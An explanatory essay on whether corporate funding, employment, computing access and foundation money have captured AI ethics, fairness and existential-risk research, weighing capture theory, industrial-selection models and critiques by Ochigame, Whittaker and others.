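# Corporate capture of AI ethics, fairness and safety research: the accusations, the money and how to judge them

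## The two research communities and who pays for them

Two communities of researchers study the harms of artificial intelligence. The ethics and fairness community works on present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and the concentration of power in a few companies. The existential-risk community tries to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics accuse both of serving the companies that build AI. Those companies pay for some of the research, employ many of the researchers and own most of the systems the researchers want to examine. The usual word for the accusation is capture, meaning a lasting shift in a body's work from its stated purpose towards the interests of those it studies or oversees.

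### The ethics and fairness community

Scholars of law, sociology and technology had written about automated decisions for decades before many computer scientists took up the subject. An early meeting point was a one-day workshop at a large machine-learning conference in December 2014. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers, Hardt and Barocas (2014), described growing anxiety about the use of machine learning in employment, health care, education and policing. By February 2018 that workshop and several like it had grown into a conference at New York University's law school, and FAT* (2018) expected more than 450 people to attend. It is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT, the community's main academic meeting. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full papers for this year's conference, about a fifth more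 than the year before.

One of the prize-winning papers of 2018 measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fair. Another examined software that helps screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Other ethics researchers care less about the classifier than about who decided to install it and who can challenge the result. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that carry old inequities into the software.

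Independent institutes do much of the community's policy work. The technology scholar danah boyd founded Data & Society in 2013 to study the social effects of data and automation. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, does policy research on commercial surveillance and corporate concentration. Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after she lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on large language models. One of DAIR's early projects used aerial images to show how apartheid still shapes land use in South Africa.

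### The existential-risk community

The AI safety community began outside universities, among people who hoped to build very powerful AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. In 2005 it began to work on the dangers instead, because its staff came to think such a system could wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford worked on the same problem, and a subculture of "rationalists" formed around Yudkowsky's writings and the blog LessWrong. Few members of either institute had a background in technical AI research, and critics have held this against them.

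Effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, brought money and recruits to AI safety research. Many of its members had concluded that extinction risk from AI was enormous and that almost nobody was working on it. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the field's largest grantmaker from the mid-2010s. Around the same time, the research became more experimental. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophers' worries into engineering problems such as "reward hacking", in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers now typically ask whether a model deceives the people testing it and how people can supervise a system more capable than themselves.

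The careers of Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote that paper, show how close the community is to the industry. Each led safety work at OpenAI. Amodei left to co-found Anthropic, a competitor, and Christiano left to start a non-profit that later incubated an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety claims. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes the whole network as one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions connect its members, who now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

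### How separate they are

Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of co-authorship links stayed inside one community. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. But 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, judging by the keywords Roytburg and Miller used to sort the papers. Some of this overlap is surely an artefact of the method, since "transparency" research on one side and "interpretability" research on the other are both about why a model gave the answer it did.

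Open hostility is rare in the academic literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model classify about 3,500 papers by how they treat the other field. More than 95% did not engage with it in any substantial way, and only 32 set out to discredit it, with ethics papers the more prone to do so. Most papers on a narrow technical problem have no reason to bring up the quarrel, so the 95% is weak evidence of bad blood. (Kasirzadeh has a post at Google DeepMind as well as a university one, a tie of the kind at issue here.)

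Some researchers belong to both communities. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) names Kasirzadeh and the philosopher Seth Lazar among the scholars trying to close the gap, and Lazar is also a sponsorship chair at FAccT. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, most of them recruited through a conference that both communities attend, they dropped the ethics and safety labels and grouped people by method. Nobody can therefore check an accusation against "the ethics people" or "the safety people" without knowing who is being accused.

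### The kinds of payer

Companies fund some of this work directly. Google, Facebook's research arm and the software firm H2O.ai helped to fund the 2018 conference. Data & Society started with a gift from Microsoft, whose last grant came in 2017, according to the institute's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023); boyd still worked at Microsoft Research when the institute wrote the statement. FAccT still accepts corporate sponsors. Under its *Sponsorship Policy*, their money goes into a common fund and they get no say over papers or speakers, though the organisers acknowledge that sponsorship raises concerns about the conference's independence and the legitimacy it may lend to sponsors. AI Now takes no corporate money. Existential-risk organisations also differ. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepts money from large AI companies, while the evaluator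 METR refuses it.

Foundations built on technology fortunes are the main support of existential-risk work. The largest, Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). On 18 November 2025 it dropped the name Open Philanthropy, saying it planned to serve many donors besides Good Ventures, and it opened its programmes to outside money as pooled funds (Coefficient Giving 2025). Sam Bankman-Fried was another big donor of this type for part of 2022, until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Ethics and fairness groups draw on technology fortunes too. Data & Society has had money from Luminate, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up, and DAIR has had money from the Kapor Center, whose founder made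 his money in software. A founder's foundation is legally separate from the company, but the founder may still own technology shares and so have something to lose from strict regulation.

Older foundations, whose fortunes came from cars, insurance or oil, mostly fund the ethics and fairness side. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* names the Ford and MacArthur foundations among its first funders. The Rockefeller Foundation also gave. None of these foundations sells AI, but they have their own programmes and preferences, and an institute that depends on their grants has to fit them.

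Governments fund both communities, usually through research agencies. Data & Society's *Funder list* for 2014 includes the US National Science Foundation, Microsoft, Samsung's start-up accelerator and the Gates Foundation, so one institute can receive government, corporate and philanthropic money in the same year. On the safety side, Britain's public research agency ARIA runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. Governments also have interests of their own, since they buy AI for policing and defence and want their own country's AI industry to do well.

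The newest funders are employees who give away company shares. The newsletter Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity and that the company let staff sell some of their stock in early 2026. Many of these donors have links to effective altruism, and the likely recipients include evaluators of Anthropic's own models. The gifts come from individuals rather than the company, but donors who still hold shares gain when the company does well. METR therefore also turns down money from AI company executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions.

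### Industry ties other than money

An industry tie is any funding, employment, equity, computing resources or privileged access that a researcher or group receives from a company. Employment includes part-time and visiting posts. Equity matters because its value depends on the company's success, which a critical report or a new law might affect.

Computing power belongs on the list because much research cannot happen without it. Less than a decade ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Today, Campos and Schiff point out, only the largest companies have the data and infrastructure to develop leading models. A university group that wants to study training at that scale needs someone else's machines. A company that lends them is providing something worth a great deal of money, and it can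 decline to do so the next year.

Access to models can influence researchers in a similar way, even when no money changes hands. A company decides which outsiders may test a model before release, for how long and with what tools, and it may attach conditions to what they publish. An evaluator with a harsh finding has reason to worry about whether the company will invite it back. But an evaluator that refuses privileged access may learn much less about the model, so a rule against all ties would exclude some of the best-informed critics along with the compromised ones. Every tie on this list can create a conflict of interest, meaning that it could bias someone's judgement, but showing that it did takes further evidence.

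### The accusations

Critics accuse companies of funding ethics and fairness research, and employing the people who do it, to make it less threatening to them. They say the money steers researchers towards technical fixes and voluntary principles that leave the business model alone. They call the result ethics washing, which means using ethics programmes to improve a company's image or avert regulation without changing its conduct.

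Critics accuse existential-risk researchers and effective altruists of drawing money, attention and legislation away from people whom AI harms now by talking about future extinction. Roytburg and Miller call this accusation the "distraction argument". Critics also say that such talk flatters AI companies by making their products sound almost all-powerful, and that the community supplies those companies with staff and a reputation for responsibility.

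People in the field share these suspicions. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people involved in the conference, and respondents complained of outsized industry connections and asked for more openness about them. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so the survey is evidence that the complaint existed but weak evidence of how common it was. The following year, after a letter of concern, FAccT formally reviewed its corporate sponsorship. Its *Sponsorship policy review* (2023) covered money for the conference itself but not sponsored research. Gebru has doubts about foundations too. In an op-ed quoted in Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021), she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy. DAIR planned to earn more of its income from consulting for that reason.

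Existential-risk researchers have long argued over a grant that Coefficient Giving made to OpenAI in its early years. Some say it helped speed up the technology they fear. Its defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her claim could be true, but she has a stake as a disappointed applicant, so it needs other evidence. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides too large a share of the field's funding, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

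Investors and officials who oppose regulation accuse people who warn about AI of standing to gain from it. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition in which sincere "Baptists" campaign for a ban and "bootleggers" profit from it. He suggested that some of AI's apparent Baptists are paid to attack it by universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets. In his manifesto that October, he treated the two research communities alike, including both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" in a list of enemies quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would suit it.

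## What capture means and what would prove it

Most of these accusations rest on an idea that comes from the study of government agencies. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was occupational licensing, which protects people already in a trade by keeping newcomers out. He later recommended finding out who gains from a rule and concluding that its makers intended the gain. But every rule benefits someone, so identifying who gained doesn't show that they had anything to do with the rule.

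Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for a good deal more. They define regulatory capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should:

1. give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove it wrong;
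2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence of a motive or a benefit does not meet this standard. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president in a letter to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because he expected it to favor the railroads more as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

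Hardly any real case would meet this definition. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in New Rambler Review, calls it exceptionally demanding and notes that the people who proposed it half admit this in a footnote. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry to the American airline business, but even there they find it hard to prove the industry's part. They accept that they will miss some real capture because they think false alarms are the more common mistake.

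Intent is especially hard to show when everyone involved is sincere. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), a chapter of the same book, looks at the American regulators who loosened the rules on banks before the crash of 2008. Many seem to have believed that what was good for the banks was good for the country. Kwak calls this cultural capture, in which an industry gets its way without bribes or promises of jobs because its regulators have come to share its views. He concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it decided the outcome, since people have many reasons for their beliefs. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the hard part had been telling cultural capture from ideology. Carpenter and Moss still count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms set out to produce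 it.

### When the body is a research field

A critic can compare an agency's conduct with the duties set out in its statute. A research field has no statute, and the closest equivalents are the mission statements of particular institutes and conferences, so an accuser has to say which body has departed from which purpose. An institute founded to prevent human extinction has not departed from its purpose by ignoring biased hiring software, although a critic may well think that purpose was a poor choice.

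Agencies also make decisions on known dates and leave a record. When the main regulator of America's national banks proposed in 2003 to override more state laws, it received over 2,700 comment letters, and Kwak could report that most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The direction of a research field, by contrast, results from thousands of choices about what to study, whom to hire and which papers to accept, so it can shift a long way without anyone intending it. If capture means a lasting shift towards the interests of those a body studies, it does not require intent, which makes it easier to prove. But evidence that the field has shifted does not prove misconduct by anyone in it.

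A finding that suits a company may still be true, and other researchers can check it by repeating the study. But repeating a study can't show what the field ought to have studied instead, so it is no check on the choice of topic.

Economists have applied capture theory to their own profession. *Preventing Economists' Capture* (Zingales 2014) argues that capture is so common among regulators because ordinary incentives can produce it without corruption, and that economists face much the same incentives. Zingales, himself a business-school professor, found that papers with pro-management conclusions are more likely to be published in economics journals and to be cited, and that business-school faculty write more of them. This pattern fits capture, but it would also appear if the pro-management papers were simply better, and publication counts alone cannot separate the two explanations.

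### Four claims in one

The sentence "The industry has captured this institute" contains four claims, and people often treat evidence for the first as proof of the fourth.

The easiest part to prove is that a tie to a company exists. Grant databases, funding statements, CVs and contracts usually show it. The tie's date and size also matter, since a grant that ended years ago is different from a current salary.

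Whether the tie creates a conflict of interest depends on the question under study. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe the usual worry as a secondary interest, such as profit, overriding a primary one, such as truth. To show a conflict, an accuser must say what the payer would gain or lose from a given answer, and what the researcher would lose by giving an answer the payer dislikes. Money from a chip maker creates an obvious conflict in a study of export controls on chips, but very little in a study of child-welfare hotlines. A grant that covers most of an institute's budget and must be renewed every year creates a stronger conflict than a single gift with no conditions.

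The claim that the tie changed findings or topics is causal, so it needs a comparison, such as the same group before and after the money arrived, or similar groups with and without it. A document in which the payer asks for a change would be stronger evidence. Research on regulators has often fallen short of this standard. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, describes several generations of scholars who found agency decisions partly correlated with what industry wanted.

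Finally, the accuser has to show that the change served the payer against the public. Some changes serve both, such as a method that makes a model less likely to invent facts, which is good for sales and users. The accuser has to say what the public needed from the research and why it got less of it, judging by what people could have known at the time. As Kwak argues about the banks, a bad outcome does not prove that the policy was unwise when it was adopted.

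Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, show how easily these claims are confused. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to event sponsorship, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. But an instance of sponsorship shows only a tie, and they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The labels are also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately. Before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

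Holly Elmore's charge against Coefficient Giving concerns the third and fourth claims. Its refusal to fund her group could be evidence for them, but only alongside evidence of why it refused, such as internal correspondence or its treatment of similar applicants who posed no threat to Anthropic.

### What the field would have produced otherwise

The third claim compares what a field produced with what it would have produced under other funding, and nobody can observe the latter. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, says that arguments about capture always depend on a difficult counterfactual inquiry like this, and that almost any policy can appear to serve the public interest.

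A comparison with "other funding" also has to specify which funding. One complaint is that company money pushed fairness researchers towards technical fixes. If the same sum had come from a government science agency, reviewers trained in computer science might have preferred technical fixes too. If it had come from a foundation with a civil rights programme, there would probably have been more work on law and institutions. With no money at all, there would have been fewer papers of every kind. Each comparison gives a different estimate of the effect of the company's money. Engstrom makes the same point about regulators, arguing that anyone who wants to take a decision away from an agency because industry influences it should first ask whether Congress or the courts would do better, since well-organised interests tend to do well there too.

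The choice of comparison also affects the remedy. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests reduce the value of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong when it would be better to scrap the regulation or start again. They complain that accusers tend to leap from any sign of capture to abolition. A reader who rejects every company-funded paper on AI makes the same leap, overlooking that a field can be well worth having even if it would do more good under better funding.

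### How influence works

A payer can influence research in at least five ways, and each leaves different evidence behind.

Direct pressure is the plainest form of capture. A company asks a researcher to drop or soften a finding, or threatens to end the funding or go to court. Writing about regulators, Carpenter and Moss distinguish such threats from implicit bribes, because a threat may scare off an official who wants to serve the public. Pressure tends to leave evidence such as emails, contract clauses and witnesses, so an accuser should be able to produce some of it.

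Researchers can censor themselves without being asked. In the Chicago Booth version of his essay on capture, *Preventing Economists’ Capture*, Zingales observes that regulators' skills are specific to the industry they oversee and that many of their best job prospects lie inside it. A safety researcher whose obvious next employer is a leading AI company and a fairness researcher who hopes to join a company's ethics team are in the same position. Papers that were never written can't be examined, so the evidence would have to come from abandoned drafts, anonymous surveys and the testimony of people who no longer need such a job.

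Researchers can also depend on a company for access. Zingales argues that economists who want a firm's private data have to build a reputation for treating their sources nicely. Evaluators who hope to be invited back to test a model are in the same position. Comparing their reports with those of outsiders would do little to show whether access biases them, since a milder report might reflect either gratitude or better information.

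Kwak calls capture through a shared outlook "cultural capture". He argues that people more readily adopt the views of those they see as their own group, those of higher status and those in their social circle. In one supporting experiment, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another, players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, though the label was in effect random. These were games for small sums, and judgements about a bank or an AI model involve evidence that might outweigh group loyalty or status. The effect can also favour groups other than companies, since a researcher may live among activists or effective altruists. Disclosure does little about this influence, because lists of grants leave out friendships.

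The last way is selection, which can change a field while leaving every person in it exactly as they were.

### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner start with a dispute among cardiologists in the late 1970s over drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients lived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which they could measure in days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method. These researchers published more, wrote textbooks and advised the US drug regulator, and their method became the standard one. Then a large randomised trial, reported in 1989, found that the drugs raised the death rate. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

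Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies paid him. Winkle changed his mind when he saw signs of deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

To check that selection could do this by itself, Holman and Bruner built a computer model of researchers whose judgement money cannot affect. It works like this:

1. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments. Treatment A, which stands for leaving the patient alone, succeeds 50% of the time. Treatment B, the drug, succeeds 45% of the time.
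2. Each researcher has a method of measuring success that shifts these rates up or down at random, so some methods make the drug look better than it is. The spread of the shifts represents the diversity of methods in the field.
3. In every round, each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever treatment they currently think better. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using their own results and those of their contacts.
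4. Now and then a researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of someone already in the field, and the chance of copying any given person is proportional to the number of trials that person runs.
5. A company pays for extra trials, but only by researchers whose methods flatter the drug by more than a set margin.

The company's money made the field less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more money made this worse. Funded researchers supplied more of the evidence and trained more of the newcomers. When every researcher used the same method, the company could not select researchers by method, and its money did not have this effect.

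Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded researchers on merit, judged by how productive they were. This made matters worse, because the company's money had already made the researchers it favoured more productive. The agency helped only when it ignored trials that the company had paid for.

The model assumes that the company can see in advance whose method will suit it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, thought this unrealistic and built a version with 100 scientists in which the company has to learn by trial and error whom to fund. The company could still keep the field from agreeing on the truth. A second funder that chose scientists at random counteracted this effect, but less well when methods varied widely.

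Selection can distort research even when the researchers are honest, but none of this shows that it has distorted AI research. One condition to look for is disagreement about methods, which is common in AI research. Beyermann argues in *Bending pharmaceutical science* that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit industrial selection because they limit the diversity of methods. AI researchers work under few such rules.

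### A worked example

The arithmetic of selection is simple enough to do by hand. The numbers here are invented.

In a hypothetical field, one funder supports 100 research groups, 50 friendly to it and 50 critical. Each year, 90% of the friendly groups and 80% of the critical ones keep their grants. After the first year, 45 friendly and 40 critical groups remain. New groups fill the 15 vacancies. Their founders trained with the surviving groups, so the new groups split in about the same proportion, eight friendly and seven critical. The field is now 53% friendly.

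The ratio of friendly to critical groups grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, each year. After ten years it is 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.25 to 1, so roughly 76% of the groups are friendly even though no one has changed their mind.

In the first year, the funder drops ten critical groups and five friendly ones. A gap of that size could easily be chance, and the funder might have a respectable reason for each decision. Recruitment then widens the gap, because the surviving groups train the newcomers. If newcomers came equally from both camps, the friendly share would reach only about 63% after ten years and would never pass two-thirds, so recruitment accounts for about half of the ten-year shift.

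The same figures could appear in a field without capture. The friendly groups may do better work, in which case any sensible funder would renew more of their grants. To tell the difference, someone would have to examine the rejected applications, ideally by having reviewers rescore them without knowing which camp they came from.

### Paying for work one believes in

A funder may answer that paying for work it believes in, as every funder does, is not capture. Engstrom gives this reply some support when he says that capture through ideas begins to look like the marketplace of ideas, where some win and some do not.

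The reply is often right. A foundation that wants less discrimination pays people who study discrimination, and a donor who fears human extinction pays people who study that risk. If the recipients do the work they said they would do, and the payer has no stake in the companies under study, then the money has not shifted the research towards those companies' interests. It may still have a selection effect, a change in the field that comes from who gets funded. Where one donor supplies most of the money, that effect can be large and harmful, because researchers who disagree with the donor have nowhere else to apply. That is a good reason to want more donors, but it is not capture by industry.

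The reply is weaker when the recipient is supposed to be neutral. A campaign group can take money from people who share its aims without misleading anyone. But an evaluator's verdict should not depend on who pays, and it does when a company picks an evaluator whose outlook suits it, even if the evaluator is honest.

Funding is weakest as evidence of capture when the funder's beliefs and interests agree. The tobacco industry, as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto mention, paid for research on the genetic causes of cancer. Genes do affect the risk of cancer, and the scientists may have been sincere, but the industry obviously stood to gain from evidence of any cause other than cigarettes. An AI company that funds research on voluntary safety testing may believe in it and may also hope that it will make a law unnecessary. The grant alone doesn't show which motive led the company to fund the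 work. It is more informative to see how a funder responds when a researcher it chose reports something that will cost it money, as the drug companies had to with Winkle.

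## The charge against AI ethics and fairness research

Most people who accuse AI ethics and fairness research of serving companies work in the field or used to. Some have read the drafts and attended the meetings they complain about, and some have worked for the companies. They do not all mean the same thing by the accusation, so a reply to one of them often does not answer the others.

### Ethics in place of law

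In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger warned that technology companies were funding academic ethics to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation. He called this an "industry" of ethics washing, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

That December, Rodrigo Ochigame made a much more detailed accusation. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate student in the AI ethics group that Joichi Ito ran at the MIT Media Lab, left over Ito's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and then described the group's work in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). The article's main claim is that Silicon Valley promoted "ethical AI" as a lobbying effort and that universities lent it respectability.

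The argument starts from a government's three options for a new technology: leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or even ban the technology. Companies welcome voluntary principles and tolerate adjustments, but they fight restrictions. Ochigame argues that research on "bias" and "fairness" suits them because it implies that a product needs adjusting rather than restricting. By the end of 2019, four American cities, including San Francisco, had banned facial recognition. Microsoft was meanwhile lobbying, most notably in Washington state, for laws that required tests for bias instead. A large company may even prefer a mild law to none, since it can afford compliance staff that smaller rivals cannot.

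Ochigame also points to the timing of the companies' ethics initiatives. In 2018 the press reported Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police and Microsoft's contract with US immigration enforcement. That year Microsoft and Google published principles for AI, while Facebook and IBM announced tools for finding bias. In early 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon joined the US National Science Foundation in a $20 million programme on fairness. The timing is consistent with a lobbying campaign, but the companies could also have been responding to embarrassment or to their own staff, who were protesting by the thousand.

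The better evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and which universities and charities joined. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would have ended cash bail and expanded the use of software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use such software at all. It relies on arrest and conviction records, which are a poor guide to how a person will behave. The Partnership's draft instead listed minimum requirements for using the software responsibly. Ito agreed there was a problem and complained to a hedge fund manager that people in the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed a member.

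These messages are the kind of evidence a charge of capture needs, but they support a weaker conclusion than Ochigame draws. The Partnership responded to the criticism by adding to its final statement that many experts think nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a meek concession that did the big companies no harm, because none of them sold the software. But if they did not sell it, they also had little to gain from a soft statement. They may have cared about the precedent, since all five were in the facial recognition market, but the messages do not show that.

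Ochigame goes furthest in describing the whole field as one "conjured by a corporate lobby". This claim rests partly on an interview with Cynthia Dwork, lead author of an influential 2012 paper on algorithmic fairness, who was then at Microsoft. Discriminatory advertising had long troubled her, and her managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was building a new advertising system and wanted to keep it free of regulatory problems. Ochigame believes that her intentions were honest. If so, Microsoft's support illustrates a selection effect but does not show that companies invented the field. The 2014 fairness workshop also predates the Partnership by two years. Ochigame concedes that some of the research is useful and nuanced but says, without giving a count, that most of the well-funded work follows the companies' agenda.

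The Intercept disclosed that its funder, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, was also a main source of money for the $27 million fund through which Ito financed AI ethics projects. If that tie had any effect, it should have made the article kinder to Ito.

More recent critics have broadened the charge. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, accuses the leading companies of setting up university centres for ethics but never for governance, thereby drawing in bright people who might otherwise have worked on enforceable rules. Ito's fund, which had "governance" in its name, seems to contradict the "never", although most of its money came from investors and a foundation rather than companies. Mulgan considers the companies' interest in model safety a distraction too. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, likewise applies the term ethics washing both to algorithmic fairness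 and to value alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human values. On this view, the existential-risk community is open to the same charge.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but objects that some critics have come to see moral philosophy itself as a public relations exercise, an alternative to political organising or an ivory-tower pastime. She replies that moral philosophy is a way of judging between policies, including between self-regulation and law. Someone who calls a company's ethics board a sham is making a moral argument. Her reply defends ethics as a discipline but doesn't defend the ethics board. Nor does Harcourt (2026), who warns in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Harcourt directs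 an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, so he has some stake in the field's reputation.

### Dependence on the companies' machines

Meredith Whittaker worked at Google, co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from huge stores of data and computing power, which a few companies own, and owed little to new scientific ideas. Researchers who want to study this kind of AI therefore depend on the companies they ought to be scrutinising. This argument would hold even if no company had ever funded ethics research to improve its image.

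*The steep cost of capture* (2025), a blog commentary with the same title as Whittaker's own piece, breaks the rest of her argument into steps. Companies fund research on large language models and so raise its prestige. Academics who want to succeed at it need donated data and cloud computing, and to keep the donors happy they praise the models and shun the sceptics. They still look impartial, so their support helps the companies win government funding for AI, most of which ends up with those companies. Whittaker also objects to subtler ties, including company-sponsored doctorates, company offices on campus and Amazon's partnership with the National Science Foundation, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. The article also reports her complaint that Stanford rebranded large language models as "foundation models" after researchers had criticised them under the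 old name.

Whittaker draws a parallel with the Cold War, when the US military had great influence over American science. She argues that this influence shaped what academics came to know and that dissenters were punished. In later posts, she writes that academics can now either pay full price for computing, which no university can afford at the scale of the largest models, or get it cheaply by taking a job or a second affiliation at a company. She thinks most proposed remedies would extend the companies' control.

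The dependence is real, but it matters more for some projects than for others. A study of a child-maltreatment hotline or of aerial photographs of South African townships doesn't need a supercomputer. Studying how the choice of training data affects a leading model's biases does require help from the company that made it. Fairness researchers do both kinds of work, so Whittaker's argument applies to part of their field. It arguably applies with more force to technical safety research.

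The weakest step in Whittaker's argument is the claim that dependence leads to praise. The blogger raises two objections to it. The first is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all built strong models without being old technology giants, so the story is not simply one of incumbents fooling everyone else. The blogger grants, however, that new companies leave academics just as dependent on the industry's goodwill. The second is that if larger models work better, they would have attracted money and prestige without any capture. This objection is harder for Whittaker to answer, because it offers an innocent explanation for the pattern she describes. Choosing between the two explanations would require evidence about how researchers who use company computing differ from those who don't.

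### Technical answers to political questions

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) accused FAccT of corporate capture in a paper presented at the conference, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They argue that companies take part enthusiastically because doing so certifies their commitment to ethics and spares them from confronting the people their products have harmed. They also argue that FAccT papers tend to treat a harm as a fault in the data or the model that a technical change can fix.

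American hiring guidelines show how this can happen. They define adverse impact as selecting one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If a screening program selects 50% of men, it must select at least 40% of women. A researcher can test that precisely, and a company can adjust its program until it meets the threshold. The threshold doesn't address whether employers should rank people by computer games at all, or what a rejected applicant can do. Young and colleagues' main example is an audit of a program that ranks applicants this way. The vendor helped fund the audit and then used it in its marketing.

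They also object that company-funded studies and radical critiques appear in the same conference proceedings with the same authority, which gives an impression of consensus. Critics who publish or review there, they argue, end up endorsing research they would otherwise reject. At least nine members of the steering committee gave technology companies as their affiliation in 2022, and nobody on the executive committee came from a civil rights or activist group. Young and colleagues want open debates on the main programme and many more activists at the conference, perhaps a majority. They disclose that one of them had recently been an intern at Microsoft Research and that they know the founder of a competitor to the hiring company they criticise.

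Company money may not have caused the technical slant, since computer scientists might have preferred technical fixes whoever paid them. Young and colleagues cite a review of four years of papers from FAccT and a sister conference, which found a strong tendency towards abstract discussion without specific harms but did not measure what caused it. Young and colleagues' argument may also be impossible to disprove. They draw on theorists who hold that academic critics of the university only strengthen it. If critical papers at FAccT support the companies as much as uncritical ones do, nothing the conference published could count against the charge.

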